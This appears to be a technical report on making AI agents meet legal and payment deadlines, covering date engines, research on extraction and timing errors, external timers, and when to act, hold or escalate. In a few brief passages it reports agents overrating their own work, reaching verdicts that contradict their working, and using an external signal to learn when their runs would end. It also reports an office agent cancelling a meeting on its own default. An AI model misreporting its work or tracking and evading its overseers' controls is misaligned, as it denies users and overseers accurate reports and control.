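An ordinary program can do all the counting and converting in the last two sections exactly if it gets the right inputs. It can't read a docket and recognise which entry is the judgment, but a language model often can. The main remedy for date errors is therefore to split the work. The model reads the documents and writes down the trigger event, the period and the rule. Deterministic code, called a date engine, then uses these to compute the last day and the cut-off.

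For the Los Angeles appeal, the model would give the engine the date judgment was entered (25 November 2026), the 30-day period, Appellate Rule 26(a), California's holidays and the time zone America/Los_Angeles. The engine would return a deadline of Monday 28 December, with a cut-off at 08:00 UTC on the 29th. The model only copies dates from documents and never calculates them.

BoundaryML (2025), which makes software for structuring models' output, recommends the same division for everyday phrases such as "next Friday". The model only tags each mention of a date, and code then works out the actual date from today's date and the user's time zone.

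The code a model writes needs to be executed. Tong, Feng and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Is Code Better Than Language for Algorithmic Reasoning?*, using a benchmark of 40 algorithmic tasks. Running the model's code beat reasoning in words by 31.6 percentage points. When the model wrote code and then worked out the output itself, the gain was only 0.15 points. An agent that prints a sensible-looking script followed by a date may therefore have guessed the date.

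*Engineering an Agentic Scheduler* (Sze and Zhang, November 2026), a post on Microsoft's developer blog, describes a deployed system that divides the work between model and code a little differently. It schedules martial arts training for teams that share a hall. One programme needs two two-hour sessions at least two days apart. Before scheduling starts, the application turns such requirements into typed constraints, and a person can add guidance. The agent then looks up free slots through tools and proposes sessions, while code checks durations, spacing and conflicts.

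Sze and Zhang have the model interpret preferences that are hard to write as rules, such as keeping Friday fairly light. Calculating a court deadline involves no such preferences, so the model can do less. Their post describes a design, and the best measurements of how well the split between model and code works come from the UK tribunal study.

### From a judgment to a deadline

Zhyrko and colleagues built a system for the time limits on British employment claims. An extractor turns a tribunal's judgment into a graph of facts, each with a date, a name such as "dismissal" and a role such as start or end. A link between two facts can record how one date follows from the other, for example "three months after". If someone corrects a date, the system's engine can recompute every date that depends on it.

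The same extractor reads the statute and returns the period and the legal concept it runs from, such as the "effective date of termination". A person confirms the counting convention once for each statute.

The system then has to match the legal concept to a fact in the case. This is difficult because the judgment may call the event a dismissal but also mention a dismissal letter, a grievance and several hearings. A matching program compares the names of these events with the statute's terms and ignores events that are only procedural.

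If one fact fits, the engine adds the calendar months, subtracts a day and allows for any pause during conciliation. It returns the deadline with the trigger event, the rule and the intermediate dates. If no fact fits, or if several fit but have different dates, it returns "indeterminate" with the reason.

The researchers first tested the calculation alone, on 210 generated questions full of awkward dates such as 31 January and 29 February. The engine answered all of them correctly, as working calendar code should. Two small models that answered directly, Gemma 4 E4B and Llama 3.1 8B, scored 78% and 20%. Llama did worst when a question changed the first date in a chain and the later dates had to move with it. It often repeated the old dates instead. Even a crude calculator that started from the right date scored 41%.

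### Seven real rulings

For a more realistic test, the researchers took six appeal judgments from 2025 and 2026. One involved two statutes, so there were seven rulings on whether a claim was in time. The researchers checked the facts against the text by hand and gave them to the engine. Four language models instead received the statute, the conciliation rule, and copies of the judgments with every statement of the deadline or of whether the claim was in time removed.

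| System | Verdicts matching the tribunal | Exact deadlines | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 3 of 7 | 3 of 6 | 50.5 days |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 99.0 days |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 3 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 77.3 days |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 1 of 7 | 0 of 6 | 87.2 days |
| Engine with verified facts | 6 of 7 | 2 of 2 | Not given |

The engine's task was easier because it didn't have to read anything. The researchers also scored deadlines differently, comparing the engine only with the two deadlines that judges had written down, and the models with six reference deadlines, most of them calculated. In the one ruling the engine missed, the judgment did not give the conciliation dates, and the engine reported that they were missing.

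GPT-5.4 took off the extra day correctly in all seven answers, but in two of them its verdict contradicted its correct working, so its mistakes were not mainly in counting. The answer format put the verdict before the arithmetic, so the model may have settled on a verdict too early, or calculated first and misreported the result. Code that derives the verdict from the dates avoids both problems.

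Two models also calculated that a claim was late but then answered according to what the judgment seemed to imply. A party appeals a ruling it lost, so knowing who appealed hints at the original outcome even after the researchers have removed the verdict.

One disagreement was about law rather than dates. All four models chose an end date for a continuing series of acts that was 206 days away from the tribunal's. The appeal court said the tribunal's choice was open to it, so another view was arguable. A date engine can compute the deadline under each view, but it can't determine which view is legally correct.

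### When the software also has to read

The results were much weaker when software had to find the facts. In 41 contracts, a language model found 92 links between dates, and an older rule-based extractor found 11. Only 10 of the model's links and 9 of the extractor's contained enough information to use in a calculation. The researchers checked these against the text and found that three of the model's and one of the extractor's were correct. The model's three correct links all came from sentences that named the period and the event together, such as "within one month after the entry into force". One of its wrong links had the right period, 21 days, but counted from the date of a letter instead of the agreement's entry into force.

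The researchers ran the whole system on the tribunal judgments without human help. They gave two extractor models the full and the redacted text of all seven cases, for 28 attempts in total. With the best combination of model and text, the extractor found the right trigger event in six of the seven cases. Across all 28 attempts, the engine answered only 14, mostly because the matching program could not connect the statute's term with the name the extractor had used.

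Twelve of the 14 answers had the right verdict, but only nine had the right number of days. The other three had the right verdict despite the wrong count because the claims weren't close to the deadline. In one of them, the software had started the period 206 days too early and treated an internal grievance as the tribunal claim.

### The 427 shifted cases

Seven rulings are too few to estimate an error rate, so the researchers made 61 versions of each by moving the trigger event a day at a time across the point where the verdict changes (a boundary sweep). The engine computed the correct answers. The researchers then ran Gemma 4 E4B on all 427 versions twice, once answering directly and once extracting facts for the engine.

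| Result | Model answers directly | Model reads, engine computes |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 276 (64.6%) | 258 (60.4%) |
| Wrong | 151 (35.4%) | 28 (6.6%) |
| Declined | 0 | 141 (33.0%) |
| Correct among the 286 that both answered | 61.2% | 90.2% |

If a refusal counts as an error, the split system did slightly worse, but it gave only 28 wrong answers, compared with the other system's 151. That is much better for a deadline-bound agent, because the agent can respond to a refusal, whereas nobody may notice a wrong deadline until it has passed.

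When the model answered directly, it did better on the cases that the split system declined (71.6% correct) than on the others (61.2%), so the refusals didn't pick out the hardest cases. The system declined 77 times because it found no fact to match the legal concept and 64 times because several candidate facts conflicted. It never declined because of the arithmetic. Better matching of facts to legal concepts might therefore let the system answer many of these cases.

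An agent could fall back on the model's direct answer whenever the engine returns no answer. That would have raised the total to 359 correct answers out of 427, or 84%, but 40 of the 141 fallback answers would have been wrong with no warning.

Most of the system's remaining errors came from reading. It was correct 98.3% of the time when it had the right trigger event and about half the time when it had the wrong one. Its verdicts also followed the deadline more closely than the direct answers did as the date moved. A perfect system would have changed its verdict seven times, once for each ruling. The split system changed its verdict 24 times, and the direct answers changed 68 times.

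The 90.2% score is not a reliable estimate of general accuracy. The engine generated the answer key, so if the researchers had misread a statute, the same mistake would appear in both the answers and the key. The 427 cases are also variations on only seven original cases. If each of the seven counts equally, the scores on cases that both methods answered are 87.1% and 66.1%. On one of the seven, each method was right less than half the time.

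The sweep covered only two small models, and with the second, Llama 3.1 8B, the system declined 59% of the cases. A stronger model would probably extract more of the facts, but it might also do better when answering directly. All the rulings come from British employment law.

The experiments don't show that an agent needs a graph. Zhyrko and colleagues say that a flat record of the facts might work as well for tribunal deadlines, where the engine needs only a few dates. The graph is more useful when correcting one date changes several others. The method has no advantage on questions without arithmetic. On a benchmark that asks which of two legal events came first, it answered at most 28% of the questions, and answering directly worked better.

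### Whether the model calls the date engine

An agent with a date engine may still answer from memory. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested when models use tools, and included questions about dates. The models had three tools, which added days to a date, counted the days between two dates and found the weekday of a date. An easy question asked for the number of days between 3 and 18 January, and a medium one asked for the number between 25 February and 10 March 2024, a period that includes a leap day. A hard question asked for the weekday of 15 August 2027.

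These date questions made up 150 of the 2,250 single-step questions, and the published scores combine them with questions on subjects such as arithmetic and ciphers. The six models, from the Qwen3 and Llama 3 families, had between 1.7 and 70 billion parameters. Without special instructions, they tended to call tools too often, even on easy questions.

When the instructions described tools as expensive and told the models to use them sparingly, average accuracy on hard questions fell by 11.1 percentage points. When the instructions asked the models to consider first whether they needed a tool, Llama 3.3 70B described its plan to call one but never produced a valid call, and its accuracy fell from 83.1% to 47.9%.

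Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, found more missed calls in four smaller models with access to a calculator. They counted the calculator as necessary if the model got a question wrong at least once in ten attempts without it. The models skipped a necessary call on 3.5% to 39.0% of all 4,000 arithmetic questions, and on 24% to 75% of the questions where they needed the calculator.

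The researchers could often tell from a model's internal numbers that it needed a tool. Most mismatches between whether the model needed a tool and whether it called one arose later, when the model had to turn that signal into a call. Making models better at recognising when they need a tool would therefore not solve the problem on its own.

Newer models use code much more readily. On the 323 product tasks in *E-Bench* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 always used code for 99% of the tasks and Gemini 3.5 Flash for all of them. These weren't date tasks, though, and a model might still answer a date question without code because it looks easy.

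*Prompt Sensitivity in Tool-Augmented Model Comparisons* (2026) found that tools raised accuracy on questions a program could answer, but made comparisons between models depend more on how the request was worded. A developer choosing a model for this work should therefore try several phrasings and record how often each model calls the tool.

It is safer for the host system, rather than the model, to decide when to run the date engine. The host can run it whenever the model submits a set of inputs, and block any filing or payment whose date did not come from the engine. A date calculation takes very little compute, so there is little reason to limit calls.

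### How date code goes wrong

A date engine can't detect a wrong trigger event, and missing information can be just as harmful if the software fills it in. The rule-based extractor in the tribunal study needed a reference year for phrases such as "by 31 March", and its fixed default placed a date from a 1984 document in 2020. The researchers then took the year from the earliest full date in each document, which is a better guess but can still be wrong. If the year is missing and the action is irreversible, the engine should stop.

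Timestamps without a time zone cause errors when code compares them. Suppose the court's portal records the appeal at 07:30 UTC on 29 December, and the agent has stored the cut-off as 00:00 on 29 December in Los Angeles. If neither record includes its zone, the code will calculate that the appeal was seven and a half hours late, when it was actually half an hour early. If instead the cut-off is in UTC and the receipt is in local time, a filing at 00:30 would appear to meet the 08:00 cut-off, although it was half an hour late.

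Supplying the time zone doesn't help if the tool ignores it. The software developer Lhotka (2026) describes an assistant that tried to book a 4 p.m. meeting in Chicago and put it at 11 a.m. four times. The assistant had named the right time zone, but the calendar tool silently discarded it and treated 16:00 as UTC. The error became clear only when the assistant read back the saved event, which showed both the UTC time and the local time.

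The workaround was to convert the time to UTC before sending it, which works only while the tool is broken. If the developer fixed the tool, an agent that still sent 21:00 for a 4 p.m. meeting would book it for 9 p.m. Reading back the saved time after every booking would catch both errors.

Code that always uses the winter UTC offset for Los Angeles gives the right cut-off for the December appeal, so only a test with a summer deadline would expose the error.

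Replacing three months with 90 days is another error that may go unnoticed at first. Three calendar months can contain 89 to 92 days. Under the old British limit, an employee underpaid on 1 July 2026 had until 30 September to claim, but 90 days would end on 28 September. For an underpayment on 1 February, the limit ended on 30 April, but 90 days would end on 1 May, a day too late.

In one link that a model extracted from the contracts, the same period appeared as three months in the expression, 90 days in the attached duration and 30 in a third field. Zhyrko and colleagues avoid this kind of conflict in calculations by treating the period in the document's own units as authoritative. Their system keeps a number of days only for sorting and rough checks.

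### Why a model agreeing with itself is weak evidence

Checking a deadline by asking the model again may be harder than it seems. In the tribunal study, the researchers asked for six related facts about each case, including the deadline, the filing date, the number of days late and the verdict. Some answers had to be consistent with each other whatever the facts were. For example, the number of days late must equal the filing date minus the deadline.

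They asked the six questions separately, so that the model couldn't see its earlier answers, and then asked all six in one request:

| Model and method | Cases with a contradiction | Verdicts matching the tribunal |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, separate questions | 4 of 7 | 5 of 7 |
| GPT-5.4, one request | 0 of 7 | 4 of 7 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, separate questions | 4 of 5 | 4 of 6 |
| Gemma 4 E4B, one request | 0 of 7 | 2 of 7 |

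(Gemma's totals vary because the researchers could not interpret some of its answers.)

With one request, both models stopped contradicting themselves but matched the tribunal less often. The numbers are too small to show that a single request makes verdicts worse, but consistency didn't make them better. A likely reason is that the model can see its earlier answers and make later ones fit them, even if it started from the wrong event.

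A contradiction between answers is still useful because it proves that at least one is wrong, but answers that agree can all be wrong, even when they come from different systems. Both contract extractors attached the same three-year period to the same wrong date, and all four models' answers differed from the tribunal's by the same 206 days.

### Checking a date before using it

These results suggest a four-step check before an agent relies on a deadline:

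1. Quote the source for every input.
2. Compute the deadline by two independent routes.
3. Compare the stated conclusion with the working.
4. Reject the result if anything disagrees.

In the first step, the model quotes the exact words that support the trigger event, period and rule, and gives their location. Code then checks that those words appear in the document and that any date or number in them matches the input. This catches invented facts, but it can't show that the model chose the right event or found everything relevant.

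In a small trial of Zhyrko and colleagues' tool, a legal professional reviewed its output on three Dutch and EU immigration documents. All 18 entries were correct, but six important dates were missing, and the tool's own check for omissions caught only two. The tool had also counted one deadline from the date of a decision when the period legally ran from notification. The check should therefore also cover which other dates could start the period and why they don't.

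The two routes in the second step should differ in how they read the document as well as how they calculate. In the tribunal study, a language model translated the extracted rules into Catala, a programming language designed for law, and the Catala program recomputed the dates. Of the 45 programs, 40 ran. The two routes often described different facts, so the researchers could compare results in only 16 documents. They found 14 matching values and six mismatches, one of which revealed a period that the first route had misread because of a scanning error.

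However, when both programs start from the same misread date, they produce the same wrong answer. A better second check is to have a different model or a person read the original documents without seeing the first result, and then do the calculation with a separate date library.

In the third step, code recalculates the number of days between the filing date and the deadline, uses it to reach a verdict on whether the claim is timely, and compares both the number and the verdict with what the model told the user. This would have caught the answers in which GPT-5.4 did the calculation correctly but then called a late claim timely.

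In the last step, if the dates disagree, the agent holds the action and reports which input or calculation differs while there is still time for someone to answer. It must not settle the disagreement by averaging the dates, taking a majority vote or asking the model to explain the difference away.

The comparison has to include the inputs as well as the final date. In the Los Angeles appeal, a reader who recorded the period as 30 days and one who recorded it as one month would both get 28 December, so comparing only the final dates would miss the error.

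## Finishing and submitting before the cut-off

In the Los Angeles appeal, the agent now has a checked cut-off of midnight at the end of Monday 28 December. It still has to write the notice, submit it to the court's filing system and confirm that it arrived. It can miss the cut-off by starting too late, working too slowly or mistaking a failed submission for a successful one.

### Forecasting the work

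*AgentTime* tested how well agents predict how long a task will take them, estimate afterwards how long it took, and work for a requested length of time. The 222 tasks came from 18 existing benchmarks and included programming, computer use, web research and exam questions. The agents were Anthropic's Fable 5.1 in Claude Code, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra in Codex, each running in its developer's own host system.

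The researchers asked each agent to forecast how many minutes a task would take. They then gave it the same task in a separate session, without a time limit, and measured the running time. The median forecast was 15 minutes for all three agents.

| Agent | Median running time | Forecasts that were too high | Average overestimate | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 13 minutes | 63% | 1.3 times | 2.6 times |
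| GPT-6 Astra | 10 minutes | 66% | 1.4 times | 2.9 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 6 minutes | 83% | 3 times | 3.8 times |

The typical miss counts errors in both directions, so forecasting 30 minutes for a ten-minute task and forecasting ten minutes for a 30-minute task are both misses by a factor of three. Only the second can make an agent late. About a third of Fable's and Astra's forecasts were not too high, so their tendency to overestimate is not enough to prevent lateness.

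*Can LLMs Perceive Time?* found similar overestimates in older models. On 68 tasks that took at most about 90 seconds, GPT-5's median estimate was 6.1 times the real duration and GPT-4o's was 3.6 times. The small open model OLMo3-7B overestimated easy tasks but underestimated the hardest ones, allowing only 39% of the time it needed. GPT-5 also identified the longer task in only 2 of 11 pairs where the harder task was quicker. An agent that judges duration by difficulty could underestimate how long an easy form takes on a slow website.

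Agents estimate the length of past work better, provided they can see evidence of the time. *AgentTime* asked how long 23 finished tasks had taken, and with the full session available, Sol was typically off by a factor of only 1.07. Sessions contain many clues about time, such as file timestamps and test reports that end with "Finished in 2.34s". When the researchers removed these clues, Sol was typically off by a factor of 5.4, and Fable and Astra by about 2.6. In the older study, GPT-4o estimated 30 seconds for tasks that had taken ten minutes. A host system that deletes old tool results to save space may therefore also delete the agent's best evidence of how long it has been working.

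### What "work for N minutes" shows about deadlines

To test the third skill, the researchers told the agents to work on each task "for a full" period, which ranged from one minute to 60 hours. Each agent received every task three times, with the period usually quadrupling each time. A run was on time if its length was within 5% of the period requested.

| Agent | On time | Early | Late | Typical miss | Increase in running time when asked for 16 times longer |
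|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 63% | 3% | 34% | 1.18 times | 12.1 times |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 39% | 13% | 48% | 1.77 times | 5.0 times |
| Fable 5.1 | 4% | 55% | 41% | 2.86 times | 1.9 times |

Fable mostly worked for as long as the task needed, regardless of how long it was asked to work. It ran over on 79% of the shortest requested times and stopped early on 89% of the longest. The difference between Fable and Astra came mainly from the models rather than their host systems. When the researchers swapped the host systems on 34 of the tasks, Fable was on time in 1 of 98 runs in Codex, while Astra was on time in 27% of its runs in Claude Code.

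These scores measure whether agents work for the requested time, not whether they meet deadlines. Stopping after 62 minutes is a success if an agent was asked to work for a full hour but a failure if its deadline was one hour away, and the reverse is true of stopping after 40 minutes. *AgentTime* lists 101 of Astra's runs in Codex individually, and all of them ended after the requested time, mostly by a few per cent. If the requested times had been deadlines, Astra would have missed them all. But the wording of the request encouraged running over, so a separate test is needed to show whether Astra would also overrun an instruction to finish by 23:15.

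An agent can also use up the time without working. In 14 of the 158 Astra runs that the researchers could classify, the agent went to sleep after apparently finishing, and in 74 it rechecked earlier work. Sleeping is harmless once the court has confirmed the filing, but an agent that sleeps before sending the notice loses the time it would need for a retry.

For nearly two thirds of the tasks, the score was the same at the longest request as at the shortest, and it rose for only about a quarter. A notice of appeal is a short document, so filing it early matters more than spending hours polishing it.

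*Timely Machine* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) set models a deadline of three quarters of the time they normally took to answer a question and counted late answers as wrong. GPT-5.1 finished in time on 33% to 48% of questions, depending on the subject. It had a timer tool but used it on only 8% of questions in two of the three subjects. DeepSeek-V3.2 checked the timer on every question and still finished only 43% of the science questions in time, so having a timer doesn't guarantee that a model will stop in time.

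Ma and colleagues trained an 8-billion-parameter model with a reward that fell to zero if an answer was late. Its on-time rates rose from 30–48% to 52–56%, but it still answered late nearly half the time.

### Showing the time that remains

An agent may also lose track of a deadline during a conversation. In *Real-Time Deadlines Reveal Fragile Temporal Adaptation in LLM Strategic Dialogues* (Sehgal, Guntuku and Ungar, 2026), pairs of agents negotiated a job offer, one as the manager and one as the candidate. They had four, five or six minutes to agree on matters such as salary, bonus and holiday. Each message used up the time it would take to speak it at 150 words a minute.

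In the control condition, the agents learned the total time only at the start. In the other condition, every message also began with the time remaining, such as "137 seconds left". With GPT-5.1-chat-latest, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, pairs of agents reached a deal in 12 of 300 negotiations (4%) in the control condition and in 97 of 300 (32%) when they saw the time remaining. The offers were about equally good in both conditions, but agents that saw the time were much more likely to accept one.

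When Sehgal and colleagues limited the number of messages instead of the time, the same model reached a deal in 98% to 100% of negotiations, so the control pairs did not fail for lack of negotiating skill. Showing the remaining time also raised the share of deals from 1% to 84% in a test with a 30-second limit and no simulated speaking delay, so the delay doesn't explain the difference either.

A reminder to "act with urgency" in every message, without any numbers, produced even more deals than the countdown. In May 2026 the researchers tried two other methods on three models. Repeating the total time in every message helped two of the models a little and the third not at all. Telling the agents to work out the remaining time themselves had very different effects:

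| Model | Total time given once | Agent tracks the time itself | Remaining time shown |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-chat-latest | 1.7% | 35.7% | 23.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 43.3% | 55.7% | 70.3% |
| GPT-5-mini | 16.3% | 14.3% | 35.3% |

Showing the remaining time was the only one of these methods that helped all three models, but it did not help every model in the wider experiment. A small Qwen model reached a deal in about 31% of negotiations with or without it, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 almost never reached one. The study had no human negotiators for comparison, and its task differs from filing a document, which doesn't depend on another party's agreement. Still, a countdown adds almost no overhead, so the host system should include one in every message to the agent.

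### Working back to a latest start time

The latest start time is the cut-off minus everything that has to happen before it:

latest start = cut-off − (forecast × safety factor + submission + check + retry + margin)

The typical misses in *AgentTime* would be poor safety factors because they are averages, and an agent needs to allow for an unusually slow run. As a rough estimate, if Astra's errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, its average overestimate of 1.4 times and typical miss of 2.9 times imply that 13% of tasks take more than three times the forecast and 5% take more than six times. For a notice forecast to take 20 minutes, six times the forecast is two hours. By the same calculation, 5% of tasks take more than 5.3 times the forecast for Fable and 2.4 times for Sol.

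The bell curve is an assumption, and it fits only roughly. It predicts that 60% of Astra's forecasts would be too high, while the real figure was 66%. The 222 tasks were not court filings either. With those reservations, a factor of six gives this budget:

| Item | Minutes | Where the figure comes from |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation, 20 × 6 | 120 | Forecast assumed; factor estimated from *AgentTime* |
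| First submission | 10 | Assumed |
| Waiting for a receipt and checking the docket | 15 | Assumed |
| One retry | 10 | Assumed |
| Margin for a slow portal or a wrong clock | 10 | Assumed |
| Total | 165 | |

The latest start is therefore 21:15 on Monday in Los Angeles, which is 00:15 on Tuesday for the user in New York. Trusting the 20-minute forecast would have put the latest start at 22:55. A developer should replace the assumed figures with times measured on the real portal. The agent has to ask a person any questions before the latest start, because people need time to answer.

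The agent should plan to begin before the latest start time, and reaching that time without having begun is a warning sign. Filing this notice on the first day would be safe and would leave weeks to fix a problem.

Times measured on a quiet system can also be misleading. In *Late but Valuable*, Barazandeh, Lundell and Lugo-Martinez (2026) sent simultaneous requests to a small Qwen model on a single graphics processor. The share of answers involving reasoning that arrived within 45 seconds fell from 79.2% with eight requests to 1.4% with 56, although the server produced three times as much text in total. Many agents working towards the same midnight deadline could slow each other down in this way, so speed tests should include a busy period.

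The clock also has to start when the work becomes available. In one experiment by Barazandeh and colleagues, preparing and spacing out the requests took a median of 4.6 seconds. This delay alone made at least 96.5% of answers miss a 2.1-second limit. Agents can also start counting too late. In *AgentTime*, Fable once thought for ten minutes about a question it was supposed to work on for 75 seconds, then checked the clock and counted the 75 seconds from there. It answered after 15 minutes.

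Cases that need the most thought may also be the ones that run late. When Barazandeh and colleagues had Claude Haiku 5.5 make 1,200 simulated laboratory decisions with a limit of 2.1 seconds, its late answers would have been worth about five times as much as those that arrived in time. They also tried requesting a quick answer and a reasoned one at the same time, and using the quick one only if the reasoned one was late. In a replay of recorded answers, this did slightly better than either method alone but cost 1.78 times as much as reasoning alone. A live test was inconclusive.

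For the appeal, the agent can likewise prepare a plain, complete notice first and improve it afterwards, so that it has something valid to file if time runs short.

### Submitting when the outcome is unclear

A recipient may stop accepting submissions before the legal cut-off. A court's portal may close for maintenance at 22:00, and a bank may stop processing same-day payments at 16:00 although the invoice is due by midnight. The agent has to work back from the earlier time, so if the portal closes at 22:00, the latest start for the appeal moves from 21:15 to 19:15. Appellate Rule 26 extends the deadline if the clerk's office is inaccessible on the last day, but it doesn't define "inaccessible", so the agent shouldn't count on an outage to extend it.

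Portals can also queue a document before processing it. An "upload complete" message may mean only that the file has reached the queue. The system might still reject it because it is too large, is in the wrong format or lacks a required field.

*Words to World* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents in a simulated smart home confused a request with its result. Fifteen of the tasks had timing requirements, such as running a device for a set period or reaching a temperature by a deadline. Opus 5 in Claude Code met all the timing requirements in ten of these tasks, and Astra and Sol in Codex each did so in eight. The agents often scheduled the right kind of action, but the device was not in the required state when the time came. Dai and colleagues conclude that an agent has to check that its action had the intended effect.

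The hardest case is a timeout, when the agent sends a request and gets no answer. The request may have been lost, the court's system may have rejected it, or the system may have filed the notice and only the reply was lost. The agent can't tell which happened. If it assumes success, it may miss the deadline, and if it sends the request again, it may file or pay twice.

An idempotency key, a unique identifier for a request, solves this problem if the recipient supports it. The host system creates the key for the intended action, stores it before the first attempt, and sends it with that attempt and every retry. If the recipient has already carried out a request with that key, it returns the original result instead of acting again.

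The identifier works only if every retry of an action uses the same one and no other action does. A model that writes a new tool call for each retry may write a new identifier too, and the recipient would then treat the retry as a second payment. If the model reuses last month's identifier, the recipient may mistake this month's payment for a duplicate and never process it. Ordinary code, rather than the model, should therefore create and store the identifiers. Recipients may delete identifiers after a set period, so a retry several days later may still go through as a second payment.

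Without such an identifier, the agent should check whether the first attempt went through before trying again, for example by looking at the court's docket or the account's list of payments. These records can lag, so the outcome may still be unclear near the cut-off. The agent should then consider whether a duplicate or a missed submission would do more harm. It should refile a notice of appeal, because a second notice may mean an extra fee and a call to the clerk, while a missing one can end the case. It should hold off on resending a large payment if the late fee is small.

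The only adequate proof of success is a receipt from the recipient with the recipient's own timestamp. The US federal courts' electronic filing system issues a Notice of Electronic Filing, which identifies the case and the document and gives the time of filing. Before the agent reports success, code should check four things on the receipt:

- The case or account is the right one.
- The document or amount is the one the agent sent.
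- The status is "filed" or "paid", not "received" or "pending".
- The timestamp, converted to the cut-off's time zone, is before the cut-off.

The agent's own log doesn't meet this standard, because it records when the agent sent the request, not when the request arrived. The agent's opinion of its work is even weaker evidence. In an early study for *AgentTime*, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 overrated their own programming results by an average of 20 percentage points. In the main experiment, 56 of 1,991 runs left nothing to grade, because the agent had saved no answer or the answer was lost when the run ended.

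### A timer outside the agent

If the deadline exists only in the agent's instructions, the user depends on the agent to remember it, check the clock and stop in time. A timer in a separate program doesn't rely on the agent in this way. *AgentTime* measured its runs with such a timer, which started when the agent received the task and stopped when the session ended. The agent could read the time but could not see or change the recorded running time.

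The researchers needed only to measure a duration, so they used a timer that counts steadily even if someone resets the computer's clock. A deadline falls at a fixed time, so its timer has to follow a synchronised clock. It also has to store the cut-off as a date and time (08:00 UTC on 29 December), because a countdown of "165 minutes" could lose time if the server restarted. The timer should run on a different machine from the agent, so that one crash can't stop both.

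For the appeal, the timer would enforce this schedule on Monday 28 December:

| Los Angeles time | Action |
|---|---|
| 21:15 | Start the agent if it hasn't started, and alert the user |
| 23:15 | Stop preparation and submit the last complete version |
| 23:25 | Start looking for a receipt and a docket entry |
| 23:40 | If there is neither, send the one retry |
| 23:50 | If there is still no receipt, alert the user again |

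At 23:15 the host system should remove the agent's editing tools and leave only those for submitting and checking, because a message telling it to stop may not be enough. An agent can plan better if it knows its time limit, but it should have no way to change the timer, which would then be useless. *AgentTime* cites a public investigation from September 2026 into agents, believed to be from internal OpenAI runs, that used an external signal to find out when their runs would end.

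## Deciding whether to act, hold or ask a person

An agent whose date engine has returned no answer, or that doubts a document, can act anyway, hold or ask a person. Near a cut-off, waiting can be as irreversible as acting, so the agent has to weigh the loss each could cause. The usual advice is to ask. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026), for example, has agents escalate every irreversible action and pause until a person approves it. That works for deleting a database, which can wait, but not for the Los Angeles appeal at 23:30 on 28 December. If nobody answers by midnight, the user loses the appeal, and a later approval can't bring it back.

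### What each choice costs

*Act or Escalate?* (2026) compares the cost of an error with the cost of a person's time. The agent should ask the person if its chance of being right is below 1 − 1/R, where R is the cost of an error divided by the cost of asking. If an error costs 2,000 and asking costs 50, R is 40 and the threshold is 97.5%, so an agent that is 95% sure should ask. The formula assumes that the person always answers and that waiting does no harm.

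The model in *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) adds a fixed penalty for every period in which a task stays unfinished, and separate penalties for interrupting a person and for the time the person spends answering. The fixed penalty suits a purchase where each day of delay adds a little inconvenience. With a deadline, waiting may do no harm until the cut-off, when all the harm occurs at once.

A deadline-bound agent therefore needs a comparison that includes the chance of silence. Let p be the chance that the planned action is wrong, q the chance that nobody replies in time, r the chance that the action is still wrong after a review, and k the cost of asking. W is the loss from a wrong action and M the loss from a missed deadline. The expected costs are:

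- Act now: p × W
- Ask, and hold if nobody replies: k + q × (1 − p) × M + (1 − q) × r × W
- Ask, and act if nobody replies: k + q × p × W + (1 − q) × r × W

The factor (1 − p) appears because missing the deadline does harm only if the action was right.

Suppose that p is 5%, q is 20%, r is 1% and asking costs 50. For the appeal, assume that a wrong filing costs 2,000 in fees and legal work and a missed deadline costs 200,000. For a large payment, assume instead that paying the wrong account loses 200,000 and paying late costs a 2,000 fee.

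| Choice | Appeal | Payment |
|---|---|---|
| Act now | 100 | 10,000 |
| Ask, hold if no reply | 38,066 | 2,030 |
| Ask, act if no reply | 86 | 3,650 |

Nearly all of the 38,066 comes from the 19% chance that the agent holds a correct filing until it is too late. An agent following the usual rule would choose this option for the appeal, where it is by far the worst of the three.

The two ways of asking differ only when nobody replies. The expected loss is then p × W from acting and (1 − p) × M from holding, so acting is better as long as p is below M ÷ (M + W). That limit is 99% for the appeal and 1% for the payment, so the best default reverses. The agent doesn't have to know whether its chance of error is 5% or 15%, because both fall between those limits. This helps because a model's confidence is a poor guide to its accuracy.

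The decision whether to ask at all is closer. For the appeal, asking costs only 14 less than filing at once. If the chance of no reply rose to 50%, asking would cost 110, which is more than filing at once.

### Who decides what silence means

Filing the appeal if nobody replies is the better default on the arithmetic, but the agent should not adopt it by itself. The user bears both losses, and the agent can only guess their size. An agent that could choose its own default could also treat any unread email as permission. A person who will answer for the result, here the user or the user's lawyer, has to authorise the default before the agent needs it.

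Some early office agents had a single default for every decision. *Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011) describes Electric Elves, a system that rescheduled meetings and ordered meals for a research group at the University of Southern California. At first, an agent that had learned to leave a decision to its user waited indefinitely for an answer, while colleagues sat in the meeting room. The researchers then had the agents decide for themselves if the user didn't answer within five minutes, and one agent wrongly cancelled the group's weekly research meeting.

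The later version compared whole sequences of steps, such as asking, postponing the meeting and asking again. In slightly simplified notation, the expected value of asking a person until time T and then acting is:

EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [Qₚ(t) − C(t)] dt + S(T) × [Qₐ(T) − C(T)]

P(t) describes how likely a reply is at each time t, and S(T) is the chance that none has come by T. Qₚ and Qₐ are the values of the person's decision and the agent's, and C(t) is the loss from waiting until t. For a meeting, C grows as people wait. For the appeal, it stays near zero until the latest start time and then rises steeply, so the agent should set T no later than that time.

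Scerri and colleagues also let users forbid or require particular actions, overriding the calculation. An authorisation for the appeal should be just as specific. It might allow the agent to file one notice in one case, spending no more than the filing fee, if no reply arrives by noon on 24 December. It should also state what cancels it, such as a settlement.

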